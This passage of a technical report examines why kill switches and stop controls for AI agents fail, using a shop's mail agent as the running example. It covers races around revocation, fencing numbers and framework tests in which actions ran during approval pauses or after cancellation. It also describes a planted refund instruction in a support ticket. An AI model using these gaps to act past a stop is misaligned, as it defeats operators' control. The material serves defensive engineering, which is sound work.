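| Confirmed stopped | A recent check shows that the part can no longer act, and nothing is set to restart it | The cloud company reports the machine terminated, and the desired number of copies is zero |
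| Unknown | The check failed, its result is too old, or nobody has made one | The machine doesn't respond |

The dashboard shows the agent as "confirmed stopped" only if every part is confirmed stopped. If any part's status is unknown, it shows the whole agent as "unknown". Otherwise, it shows "stopping" if at least one part has begun to stop or has stopped, and "stop ordered" if none has.

These rules deal with each of the earlier mismatches. If someone force-deleted the Pod, the loop would be marked "unknown", because a missing entry doesn't show that the process ended. The agent as a whole couldn't be marked "confirmed stopped" while a token was still live. An unlisted copy, like the one at LiveKit, is harder to catch because it has no label, so the check on permission to send has to include the email provider's log. A dead agent would lose its "running" label once its last successful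 check was too old.

How long a check should stay valid depends on how much harm the agent could do unseen. If the shop allows three minutes, an agent that restarts just after a check and sends five emails per second could send 5 × 180 = 900 emails before the label changes to "unknown". A one-minute limit reduces this to 300, but brief network faults will then change the label to "unknown" more often.

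In the following example, the shop uses the three-minute limit and compares its new labels with the old database field:

| Time | Latest evidence | Old field | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The shop has stored the order | Killed | Stop ordered |
| 12:01 | The provider refuses the access token; the loop and the sub-agent are shutting down | Killed | Stopping |
| 12:02 | The loop's machine stops responding | Killed | Unknown |
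| 12:06 | The cloud company reports the machine terminated; checks on all the other parts succeed, and the provider's log shows no new mail | Killed | Confirmed stopped |
| 12:10 | The provider's log has been unavailable since the 12:06 check | Killed | Unknown |

The old field has the same value in every row, although the operator needs to do something different in almost every one. At 12:02 the shop should terminate the machine through the cloud company. At 12:10 it should get the log working again or ask the provider directly. "Confirmed stopped" is a weaker claim than a formal certificate of quiescence, which also has to account for work the agent has left with other programs.

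### Whether operators need one simple light

An engineer responding to an alert at night may prefer a single light showing whether the agent is on or off to a table of parts and labels, because the light is quicker to understand and harder to misread under pressure. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, similarly described killing a process at the root as "very binary" (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*).

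Bernard is right about a single process, which either exists or doesn't, but an agent has several parts, and some can stop while others keep running. In the same article, CrowdStrike explains that its switch cuts off access to models through gateways and doesn't delete the agent's code. An agent cut off this way could still have a running process and a valid token.

The dashboard can still have a single light, as long as it stays red while the agent's status is unknown and turns green only when complete evidence confirms that the agent has stopped. If unknown counted as stopped, the mail agent could send 18,000 emails during a mistake that lasts an hour. If unknown counted as running, an engineer would spend an hour checking a dead agent, which would do the shop much less harm.

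A third colour is worth adding so that the engineer can tell an agent that is still active from one that nobody can see. If the agent is still active, the engineer should try to kill it again. If nobody can see it, the engineer needs a working check, or a way to stop the agent somewhere else that doesn't depend on the missing part, such as a pause at the email provider.

A more serious form of the objection is that if an unreliable check turns the light amber every night, engineers will learn to ignore it, and it will be no better than the old field. The shop then has to repair or replace the check. It can also make an amber light easier to act on by showing a brief reason next to it, for example "machine unreachable since 02:57; terminate it through the cloud company".

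## Race conditions between a kill and other operations

Even when every part of a kill works, a race condition can leave the agent running. In a race condition, two operations happen at nearly the same time and the outcome depends on which happens first. For example, the mail agent's supervisor will leave the agent down if it checks for a stop order just after the operator stores one, but will restart it if it checks a tenth of a second earlier.

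Many races can occur during a kill because it consists of several operations in different systems, and the agent keeps working while they run. The six below arise between separate systems, though agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent's loop) also have races of their own.

### An email that passes its check just before the revocation

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | The gateway checks an email's token and finds it valid |
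| 12:00:00.1 | The gateway stores the revocation |
| 12:00:00.2 | The gateway forwards the email, and the provider accepts it |

Each step is correct, yet an email has gone out under revoked authority. Checking the token again just before sending does not solve this problem, for reasons Kleppmann (2016) gives in a discussion of programs that share a storage system. A computer can pause a program at any point, including between its last check and its next action. The network can also delay a request after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late. A delay that long could leave up to 450 of the mail agent's emails in transit to the provider when the kill command arrives.

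A receiving service avoids the race by checking and accepting each request in a single step, so that a revocation comes either before or after that step. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that each receiving service keep one ordered log, which records the requests it accepts and the point at which it installs its block. The service refuses every later request under the old authority and issues a receipt for each one it accepted earlier. Only the order within that log matters, so the clocks on different machines don't have to agree.

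The shop's gateway can keep such a log of the emails it forwards. Any email logged before the block may still reach the provider, and the shop has to find out what happened to it. If the provider takes two seconds to answer, about ten emails are waiting for a response at any moment.

### A restart during the kill

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The operator lists the agent's processes and finds the loop and one script |
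| 12:00:01 | The loop starts a second script |
| 12:00:02 | The operator kills the loop and the first script |
| 12:00:03 | The supervisor starts a new loop |

Both kills succeeded, but a loop and a script are running. Writing to `cgroup.kill` would have ended the second script too, but not the supervisor, which runs outside the group. The operator has to store the stop order before killing anything, and the supervisor has to read it each time before it starts the loop.

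A small gap remains because the supervisor can read "run" just before the operator stores "stop", then start the loop just afterwards. The shop can close it by requiring each new loop to get a fresh token before it can send anything, and by having the authorization server stop issuing tokens to the agent as part of the kill.

Zhu and Wang call anything that creates new work, such as a timer, a "generator". In their method, the operator has to switch off each generator and then find out which jobs it had already released, since one of them may still be waiting in a queue. If the operator has overlooked a generator, they can't conclude from this method that the agent has stopped.

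### A token renewed at the last moment

At 12:00:00 an engineer looks up the mail agent's tokens and finds one access token and one refresh token. Half a second later, the agent's loop exchanges the refresh token for a second access token. At 12:00:01 the engineer revokes the two tokens from the lookup. The authorization server confirms both revocations, but the second access token may still be valid for almost an hour.

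The engineer's list was out of date by the time it was used, so the shop should block renewals first and then list the tokens. In Zhu and Wang's design, the authorization server records kills and new tokens in the same ordered ledger. Any token renewed before the kill is therefore on the list, and the server refuses any renewal after it. The kill entry also stops the agent from passing its authority to a new sub-agent or obtaining wider permissions.

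This step blocks only new authority. It does nothing about tokens that the server has already issued.

### A worker that resumes after the kill

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:59:58 | The loop prepares an email, and its machine freezes |
| 12:00:00 | The operator gives the kill command |
| 12:05:00 | The operator has seen no activity for five minutes and assumes that the loop is dead |
| 12:20:00 | The machine recovers, and the loop sends the email |

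When a paused loop resumes, it continues from its next instruction as if no time had passed. Kleppmann lists several ordinary causes of such pauses, including a slow disk, a stray signal and garbage collection, in which a program stops to clear unused memory. Garbage collection has sometimes halted programs for several minutes, and the HBase database once had a bug of this kind. Neither a timeout nor a missing heartbeat can rule out such a pause.

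Waiting is a partial remedy. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes the system Google used to decide which of several programs could act at a given time. The program in charge holds a lock. If that program fails or loses contact, Chubby can keep the lock from other programs for up to a minute so that late requests have time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a minute would have been too short for the 90-second delay at GitHub. Waiting a minute before marking the mail agent killed wouldn't have caught the email sent at 12:20 either.

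### How fencing numbers work

A more reliable method is to number each grant of authority, so that the receiving service can recognise an old request however late it arrives. Kleppmann gives an example with two clients that write to the same storage:

1. Client 1 gets permission to write, with the number 33, and then freezes.
2. Its permission expires, and client 2 gets permission with the number 34.
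3. Client 2 writes to the storage server, which remembers the number 34.
4. Client 1 resumes and sends its write with the number 33.
5. The server refuses the write because 33 is lower than 34.

The server needs no information about how long client 1 was frozen, or why. The developers of etcd, a program that stores shared data for groups of machines, publish a version of this scenario that anyone can run. The user pauses the first client, revokes its permission and lets a second client write. When the first client resumes, the storage program refuses its write.

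Chubby had the same feature ten years before Kleppmann's article. A program that holds a lock can request a "sequencer", a string that contains the lock's name and number, and attach it to its requests. The receiving server checks whether the sequencer is still valid. According to Burrows, an existing file server may need only one extra number in each write request and one if-statement to reject requests with an old number.

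A kill differs from these examples because nobody takes over from the killed agent. Kleppmann's storage server gets the number 34 from client 2's write. After a kill, no program sends email with a higher number, so a gateway that only remembered the highest number it had seen would keep accepting the old one. The kill command has to deliver the new number itself. For the mail agent, it would work like this:

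1. When the shop starts the agent, the authorization server puts the number 7 in its token. The server's signature prevents the agent from changing the number.
2. The gateway accepts the agent's emails if their number is at least 7.
3. The kill command raises the agent's number from 7 to 8 at the authorization server, which then issues no more tokens with the number 7.
4. The kill command sets the gateway's minimum to 8. The gateway saves this to disk before it confirms, so a restart can't bring back the old minimum.
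5. At 12:20 the frozen loop resumes and sends an email with the number 7. The gateway refuses it.

At this point no program holds the number 8. In Zhu and Wang's design, raising the number and approving its use are separate steps, so a supervisor that restarts the loop can't get a working token until someone approves a resume.

Zhu and Wang tested which part of the kill determines the outcome. In their test program, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel, and then attempted the action anyway.

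| What the experimenters did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancelled the task and recorded the kill in the ledger, but set no fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled the task, recorded the kill and set a fence | Refused in 2 of 2 |

With the fence in place, the receiving program also refused a late action after a restart and another from a process that had loaded its data before the kill. The few cases used simulated services with no network between them, and Zhu and Wang wrote the worker to act at exactly the wrong moment. The test is good evidence that an acknowledged cancellation doesn't block a late action and that a fence can, but it doesn't show how often late actions occur in real deployments.

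### When the email provider doesn't check the number

Fencing numbers protect a service only if it checks them. Hazelcast, a product that lets programs share data and locks, issues these numbers, but the outside service has to refuse the old ones. An ordinary email provider has no reason to do this for the shop's agent. Some of Google's own servers couldn't check sequencers, so Chubby also offered the waiting period.

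The shop's own gateway, which holds the provider's key, has to check the number instead. It forwards an email only if the number is at least the gateway's minimum.

A copied provider key would still bypass the gateway, and an email forwarded just before the kill can still reach the provider. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service provides neither a full list of pending work nor an enforceable block, no test of the remaining evidence can always give the right verdict. In that case, their method returns "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change that to a success.

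A pause on the provider account can serve as a cruder fence that also blocks a copied key. But the pause applies to both the killed agent and a repaired one, so the shop can't restart the repaired agent without lifting the pause for the killed one too.

### A resume or deployment that arrives late

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:58 | An engineer starts to deploy a new version, with settings that call for one copy of the agent |
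| 12:00 | An operator kills the agent and sets the number of copies to zero |
| 12:01 | The deployment finishes and sets the number of copies to one |

The deployment has undone the kill, although nobody decided to restart the agent. A "resume" command sent at 11:59 that spent two minutes in a queue would have the same effect. One operator can also resume an agent that looks healthy while another is killing it.

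Version numbers can prevent this. When a program changes a file in Chubby, it can include the version it last read, and Chubby makes the change only if that version is still current. Suppose the agent's settings were at version 41 when the deployment read them, and the kill created version 42. The deployment's change then fails, and the engineer has to find out why.

The kill command itself shouldn't require a matching version number, because a harmless change to the settings a moment earlier could then make the kill fail. The kill should take precedence over other changes for the same reason that the mail agent's gateways should fail closed.

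Some exchanges have gone further to keep a stop in place. According to a 2019 Federal Register notice about one US exchange's kill switch, a trading firm that uses the switch can't enter new orders until it has asked the exchange verbally and staff have re-enabled the firm, so a delayed message can't restart trading. The shop could similarly require one person to request that the mail agent be resumed and another to approve the request.

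Kill commands can also arrive late or more than once. An operator may press the button again when nothing seems to happen, and software often resends a command after losing its connection. The command should therefore be repeat-safe, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once.

A kill command that adds one to the minimum is not safe to repeat. Suppose the kill raises the minimum from 7 to 8, and the shop repairs the agent and restarts it with the number 8. A delayed copy of the command would then raise the minimum to 9 and stop the repaired agent. A command that sets the minimum to at least 8 would change nothing the second time. It also works when two operators press the button at the same time, because both commands contain the same number. In Zhu and Wang's design, a repeated kill command returns the record of the original kill.

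Stock exchanges rely on repeat-safe messages for the same reason. Nasdaq's *OUCH 5.0 Order Entry Specification* (2023) explains that a firm whose connection fails can't know which of its last messages arrived. The firm can safely resend all of them, because Nasdaq ignores any new order numbered lower than the last one it processed, treating it as a repeat.

### A reused process number

| Time | Event |
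|---|---|
| 09:00 | The dashboard stores the loop's process number, 4120 |
| 11:30 | The loop crashes, and the supervisor restarts it as process 4388 |
| 11:50 | Linux gives the number 4120 to the program that sends order confirmations |
| 12:00 | The operator kills process 4120 |

The command succeeds, but it stops the order confirmations and leaves the mail agent running. Looking up the process ID again just before the kill makes this mistake less likely, but the process can still exit between the lookup and the kill.

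The operator's software needs a reference that identifies one particular process and stops working when that process ends. Chubby gives programs this kind of reference, called a handle, for its files. Burrows explains that calls using an old handle fail if someone deletes the file and creates another with the same name. Linux has an equivalent for processes, the pidfd. A signal sent through a pidfd can't reach a later process that reuses the same process number.

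A kill through the old handle would not have interrupted the order confirmations, but it would also have missed the restarted loop. The stored stop instruction should therefore name the agent, so that it covers every copy, while each command that ends a process should use a handle to that process.

### A safe order for the steps

These remedies largely determine the order in which a kill should proceed. Zhu and Wang's protocol first records the kill in the ledger, which also blocks new authority. It then sets the fences, accounts for actions that services had already accepted, and finally certifies the result. The mail agent's kill has eight steps once its tokens, processes and status record are included.

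| Step | What the shop does | What breaks if a later step comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the order to stop | Stores "stopped" as the desired state and raises the agent's number to 8 | If the processes stop first, the supervisor restarts them |
| 2. Block new credentials | Tells the authorization server to refuse renewals and sign-ins | If revocation comes first, the loop can get a new token that isn't on the list |
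| 3. Fence the receiving services | Sets the minimum to 8 at every gateway | If the shop first waits five minutes for a revocation to spread, the agent can send 1,500 emails |
| 4. Revoke | Revokes every token issued to the agent | If the processes stop first, a copied token works for longer at any service without a fence |
| 5. Stop the processes | Ends the loop, its scripts and the sub-agent | If the accounting comes first, a running script can make changes that the accounts don't include |
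| 6. Account for in-flight actions | Compares the gateways' logs with the provider's log | If the checks come first, they can all pass while ten emails are still waiting for an answer |
| 7. Check | Tries the old token and looks for running processes | If the marking comes first, the dashboard shows "killed" for an agent that nobody has checked |
| 8. Mark killed | Changes the status record | This is the last step |

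Revoking before fencing mainly causes delay, but stopping the processes before recording the order can leave the agent running indefinitely. So can revoking tokens while the agent can still renew them.

In an emergency, the operator can act before working through the eight steps in order, because the commands are safe to repeat. If the database that stores the desired state is down, for example, the agent could keep sending 300 emails a minute while the operator waited for it to recover. Instead, the operator can pause the agent's mail at the provider and send the commands for the first five steps all at once, then go through all eight again in order. The first pass stops most of the harm, and the second catches any token or process the first missed.

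If the shop needs the loop's memory for an investigation, the operator should freeze the processes in the first pass instead of ending them.

### How stock exchanges answer a cancel request

The shop needs a way to describe an email that it tried to stop but that may already have gone out. Stock exchanges have the same problem when an order trades while the trader's request to cancel it is on its way. FIX is a messaging standard that traders, brokers and exchanges use for orders. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* gives an example in which a firm orders 10,000 shares and tries to cancel after 2,000 have traded.

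| Event | Shares traded | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sends its cancel request, and the report of another 3,000 shares traded passes it on the connection | 5,000 | Partially filled |
| The broker acknowledges the request | 5,000 | Pending cancel |
| The remaining 5,000 shares trade | 10,000 | Pending cancel |
| The broker rejects the request as "too late to cancel" | 10,000 | Filled |

In another version, only 1,000 shares trade while the cancellation request is pending. The broker then confirms the cancellation, with 6,000 shares traded in total and the remaining 4,000 cancelled.

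The standard warns in capital letters that "pending cancel" doesn't mean the order has been cancelled. The warning is needed because this status takes precedence over "filled". In the third row, the order still shows as pending although nothing is left to cancel, and readers can tell this only from the number of shares traded. A dashboard for the mail agent should likewise show how many emails the provider has accepted next to any label such as "stopping". Parakhin also gives a revocation in progress its own state, and argues that analyses underestimate the damage when they treat revocation as instantaneous.

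Exchanges differ in how they report a failed cancellation. Cboe's *Cancel Reject Message Fields* lists separate codes for a request that came too late, an unknown order, and an order that already has a cancellation or replacement pending. Nasdaq has no "too late" message, because the firm would already have the trade report by the time the message arrived. Nasdaq silently ignores unnecessary requests.

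Silence is acceptable at Nasdaq because its protocol guarantees that reports reach the firm in order. The shop's email provider gives no such guarantee. If a connection fails before the provider answers, the shop can't tell whether the email went out, so an explicit answer for each email is safer.

A cancel request names a particular order, so if it arrives before that order, the exchange has nothing to cancel. Cboe's code for an unknown order can apply in this case. The shop would have the same problem if it tried to cancel emails one by one while some were still on their way to the gateway. A fence avoids this problem because it refuses any email with an old number, including one the gateway has never seen.

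Exchanges also have kill switches for a firm's whole business. A notice in the Federal Register (2014) describes an optional one at Nasdaq. When the value of a firm's completed trades passes a preset limit, the switch disables the firm's order-entry connections and cancels its open orders. Nasdaq calls this a "best efforts process". It doesn't cancel orders already sent to other exchanges. Those orders are in much the same position as emails that the provider has accepted.

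Nasdaq's order protocol has separate commands for blocking new orders and for cancelling existing ones in bulk. A firm with a faulty trading program should send the block first. If it cancels first, the program can enter new orders before the block arrives. Similarly, the mail agent can renew its token if the shop revokes the token before blocking renewals.

For the mail agent, the shop could give each in-flight email one of three labels. An email is "pending" until the shop knows what happened to it, "stopped" if the gateway or the provider refused it, and "too late" if the provider accepted it. Suppose ten emails were in flight at noon, and the provider's log shows that it accepted seven and refused two but has no entry for the tenth. The shop would record seven as too late, two as stopped and one as pending. It shouldn't resend the pending email automatically, because the customer may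 already have it. It also shouldn't mark the agent killed until it has traced that email or confirmed with the provider that it can no longer go out.

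## What the stop controls in agent frameworks stop in tests

Agent frameworks run the agent's loop and provide controls for pausing a run, cancelling it or limiting its time. A kill command may well rely on these controls. In July 2026, Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, published tests of them in six open-source frameworks. None of the frameworks stopped every action that its controls appeared to cover. A month later, in *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when an interrupted run starts again.

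### Four conditions and a scripted agent

The July tests covered LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. They checked four conditions:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no effect that ought to wait takes place.
2. After the person rejects an action, it never takes place.
3. A resumed run doesn't repeat an effect.
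4. After someone cancels a run, or its time limit passes, it causes no further effects.

A script supplied the tool calls instead of a model. This made the tests repeatable, since a model might choose different actions each time. Each tool recorded its effect in a log, which Khan then compared with what the framework had reported to the program that started the run. If a new entry appeared after the framework reported a cancellation, the cancellation had failed. The results were the same in at least three separate environments.

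| Test | LangGraph, Python | LangGraph, JavaScript | LlamaIndex | Microsoft | OpenAI | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action beside one that awaits approval | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran | Has no approval before an action |
| Action before a pause, after the run resumed | Ran twice | Ran twice | Ran once | Ran once | Ran once | No result |
| Cancelled tool on its own thread | Finished | Not applicable | Finished | Finished | Finished | Finished |
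| Cancelled asynchronous tool | Stopped | Finished | No result | Stopped | Stopped | No result |
| Tool past its time limit | Finished | Finished | Stopped | Finished | Stopped, or the framework refused the setup | Finished, and only then did the timeout appear |

CrewAI collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval pause to test. In the other five frameworks, a rejection did not stop the action in the first row, because that action had already run.

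### An action beside a paused one

A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and frameworks often run them at the same time. An approval requirement holds back only its own branch of the work. Suppose the mail agent's model requests two emails at once, a voucher that needs approval and an apology that doesn't. The apology goes out while the voucher waits, so the customer gets the apology even if the operator rejects the voucher because the agent has the wrong customer.

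A faster operator wouldn't prevent the neighbouring action, because it finishes before the framework returns control to the program that shows the approval request. Khan tested five pause lengths from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the neighbouring action ran in all 20 trials at each length.

Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval and up to three effects, to find where the pause takes effect. LangGraph runs all the branches of a step together and starts the next step when they have finished.

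| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same step as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The pause stops the run, but only at the end of the current step. The last row shows that an approval reliably holds back the actions that require it. Developers get into trouble when they expect an approval on one branch to pause the whole agent immediately. If the mail agent sends ten emails in a step and an eleventh needs approval, the ten still go out.

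### A resumed step that runs twice

When LangGraph resumes after an approval, it restarts the paused step from the beginning. If the step sends an email and then asks for approval, the customer gets the email twice. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, documents this and tells developers to put such actions after the pause, move them to a separate step, or make them safe to repeat. Moving them to a separate step worked in the random workflows, where the step with the approval ran again every time but each completed effect in the other steps ran only once.

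The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks passed this test because they save the results of completed work and reuse them. But LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* says that a step still in progress when the program saved its state runs again from the beginning, so its side effects need to be safe to repeat.

Force-killing an agent's process makes it more likely to repeat work when the shop later restarts it. In the August tests, Khan ran a two-task LangGraph workflow that saved its progress five times, and sent SIGKILL after a different save in each run. In all four runs killed before the workflow was complete, the restarted run repeated work that had already taken effect. CrewAI also repeated a completed step when a run was restored after a crash, contrary to its documentation. CrewAI's own record looked correct afterwards because it had rebuilt its count from the start, so only the outside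 log showed the repeat. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice.

Approvals can also take effect more than once. When 16 processes delivered the same approval to a paused LangGraph run at the same moment, the action ran 16 times, in all ten trials on each of two databases. A repeated approval that arrived after the run had finished did nothing. Duplicates can take effect for about as long as the approved action takes, so a slow payment request leaves more time for one to arrive. An operator who clicks "approve" twice could make the action run twice if two servers handle the clicks.

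Changing an approval is also risky. Khan had a program answer an approval request and then send a different answer to the same saved point in the run. LangGraph applied the first answer again. With two Claude models choosing the actions, the tool ran a second time under the old decision in all 80 runs. An operator who tried to withdraw an approval this way would cause the agent to repeat the action.

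### Tools that outlive a cancellation or a timeout

Some tools block, meaning that the program has to wait for them to return. Frameworks often run a blocking tool on a separate thread, which runs alongside the agent's loop in the same process, so that the loop can carry on. Cancelling the run ends the loop's wait but doesn't stop the thread, so an email can still go out a few seconds after the operator sees "cancelled". This happened in all five Python frameworks.

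Python can stop an asynchronous tool whenever the tool has to wait, because it then gives control back to the event loop. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's all stopped asynchronous tools this way. JavaScript can't interrupt an asynchronous operation like this, so the JavaScript version of LangGraph reported that it had aborted the run, but the tool still finished. Moving an agent from Python to JavaScript can therefore break cancellation even if the agent's logic stays the same.

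Time limits did not prevent the action either. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. In both, the action took place after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported its timeout only after the late tool had finished, so the caller had to wait and the action still took place.

OpenAI's framework has the most sensible timeout design. It stops an asynchronous tool on time and doesn't allow a time limit on a blocking one, so a developer can't rely on a limit that wouldn't work. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test, but one user has reported a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after a cancellation or a timeout, so the result may not hold for every kind of tool.

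Ending the whole process would also end the thread. The shop can use the framework's cancel command to stop the mail agent's loop cleanly, but it should set a deadline of a few seconds and then end the process.

### How often live models trigger the failure

The scripted tests show what the frameworks allow, but an action can run beside a paused one only if a model requests both in the same turn. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often a model combined an action that would need approval with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested both in 14% of the runs in which it requested the action needing approval, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 4%. These models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

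Khan then connected four models to a LangGraph workflow and used three tasks that had often produced combined requests. Each model had 300 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action took place during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

That makes 215 of 1,200 runs, about 18%. Whenever a model made the combined request, the action ran.

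The workflow in this test had the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. If the approval had come before the action on the same branch, LangGraph would have held the action back, as it did in all 363 such cases in the random workflows. The 215 runs show how often these models group their requests on tasks chosen for that purpose, and what happens when an approval meant to cover the whole agent doesn't. They don't show that a refund with its own approval step is issued without that approval.

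Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on ordinary tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. The models often looked up several things at once and then made changes, mostly one at a time. In 71 turns they requested an action that would need approval, and none of those turns also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns. Claude never did, but it had only 19 such turns.

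Some tasks can override this habit. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause simultaneous requests. In another test, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. A shop therefore shouldn't rely on the model's habits to keep a pause effective, even if the pause would rarely fail in its normal work.

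### A comparison with Temporal

Developers worried about repeated actions might use a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so a program can resume after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a widely used engine of this kind.

Temporal passed the test for repeated actions. A workflow carried out an action and then waited for approval. Khan shut down the program running the workflow and made a new one replay the whole recorded history. The new program took the action's result from the record, so the action ran only once. Khan had switched off automatic retries, so the test doesn't cover a tool that sends an email and crashes before Temporal can record the result.

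The other failures remained:

- **Approval:** An action on a neighbouring branch ran while the workflow was waiting for a decision, and a later rejection couldn't undo it.
- **Cancellation:** A blocking tool finished after the caller had seen the cancellation. A tool that sent heartbeats stopped, because Temporal uses the replies to heartbeats to tell a running tool that someone has cancelled it.
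- **Timeout:** A tool that ran past its deadline still had its effect after the caller had seen the timeout.

Temporal's documentation states that cancellation depends on the tool's cooperation, and it doesn't claim that waiting on one branch pauses the others. Moving the mail agent to Temporal would reduce duplicate emails, but it wouldn't give the developer a better way to stop an email that is already being sent.

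### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to approve every effect. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it sends the gate the run's identifier, a key that names the effect, and whether the effect needs a person's approval. The gate then works through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
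3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A tool acts only after SoundGate releases the action. A thread that outlives a cancellation can keep computing, but the gate blocks its next request. Other branches can keep reading and planning while one action is on hold. In the tests, SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and when Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action got through during a pause. The code around each tool was 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and the frameworks needed no changes.

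The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it added a median of about 1.1 milliseconds per write and at most 3.3, while a typical conversation took over half a minute. At five emails a second, the mail agent would spend less than 6 milliseconds of each second on these checks. In a separate test, saving each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase it, took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The gate released all 20 of the legitimate writes in the conversations. Adding the gate changed whether the agent succeeded in eight of the 20 tasks, and in three of those the agent did better with it. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in the agent's success rate.

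The gate can block a duplicate only if the repeated step uses the same key. For the mail agent, a key made from the customer's number and the date of the mailing would stay the same when a step runs again, so the gate would refuse the second email. If the loop generated a new key for each attempt, the gate would treat every repeat as new work.

Khan checked the gate's rules by machine in several ways, including a search of nearly 75 million possible states of a model of the gate. Tests and checks found two errors in early versions, one of which could have released the same effect twice. Khan then ran 12 million random operations on both the model and the real program and found no difference. These checks make a mistake in the rules unlikely, but they can't help with an email that the gate releases just before a cancellation.

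All of this holds only if no tool can bypass the gate. If a developer forgets to add the code to one tool, that tool can act without approval. To prevent this, Khan has the operating system block the tool's process from connecting to anything except the gate, so a tool without the code fails with an error. In tests with all five Python frameworks, Linux refused the unapproved connections. But the confined process can't reach the email provider either, so the shop would also need a program outside this restriction to forward the released emails. The mail agent's gateway, which already holds the provider's key, could act as the gate and forward the emails. Files and memory shared with other programs need their own restrictions, since a tool could use them to act without a network connection.

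### Whether the frameworks promised more

A framework's developers could fairly reply that they never promised to freeze the whole agent. Their documentation is uneven on this point:

- LangChain describes an interrupt as pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole run. It discusses parallel branches only where several of them ask for input at once.
- OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python tells developers that "execution pauses" when a tool needs approval, and doesn't mention other calls in the same turn.
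- OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript is more precise. The call that needs approval doesn't run, and the pause comes at the end of the turn.
- Strands Agents' *Interrupts*, from a framework that Khan didn't test, is the clearest: "All tools running concurrently that are not interrupted will execute."

Khan accepts part of this objection and describes the results as mismatches between what the controls appear to do and what they actually do, leaving the developers to decide which are bugs. The distinction makes little practical difference to an operator, because an email sent during a pause reaches the customer whether or not that behaviour is documented. Clear documentation lets a developer design around the behaviour, but a developer who had read only the Python guide would have had no warning.

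The tests cover only frameworks that a researcher can run and inspect, so they leave out hosted platforms, which could have better controls or the same faults. New releases may also change individual results. In the July tests, LangGraph was the only framework that Khan checked in more than one version.

Another weakness is that Khan designed the tests, ran them and built the product that fixes the failures. Khan declares no competing financial interest. Because the tests are scripted, others could repeat them exactly, but Khan planned to release the full files publicly only after a journal had accepted the paper.

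Other people's bug reports offer some support. Khan found 13 in the public records of three projects: six about repeated work, two about cancellation and five about pauses with parallel branches. None of those five describes an action that took place while someone was deciding whether to approve another. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens. For now, the best outside evidence that it does happen is the sentence in Strands Agents' documentation that presents it as normal behaviour.

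## Stopping sub-agents, queued jobs and shared workers

Ending a process also ends any thread that outlived a cancellation, but it doesn't stop work that the agent has already handed to another program. If the mail agent has given its sub-agent a token or put a job in another company's queue, that work will go ahead even if the shop deletes everything on its own machine.

### Work that no longer needs the agent

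Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use authority. The table shows carriers that the mail agent could leave behind. The last column is based on the kinds of evidence Zhu and Wang require before counting a carrier as closed.

| Carrier | How it could act after the kill | What would show that it no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent's token | The sub-agent keeps sending email | The authorization server has revoked every token derived from the mail agent's, and the change has had time to spread |
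| A queued job | A worker picks it up minutes or hours later | The queue refuses new jobs under the old authority, and each job it had accepted has a final result |
| A timer | It starts the next morning's mailing | The timer is off, and the shop has traced every job it had already released |
| A callback | An outside service reports a failed email, and the shop's software starts a new attempt | The shop's software refuses to start work for the killed agent |
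| A reservation | An outside company turns reserved vouchers into issued ones | The company refuses to complete the reservation, or confirms that it ended without any vouchers |

A task also becomes harder to recall as it progresses. The other company can discard a task it hasn't accepted yet. An accepted task may have its own entry in a queue, and a running one may have obtained more credentials. A task that is about to finish may take effect before the kill reaches it.

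### What a cancellation promises in MCP and A2A

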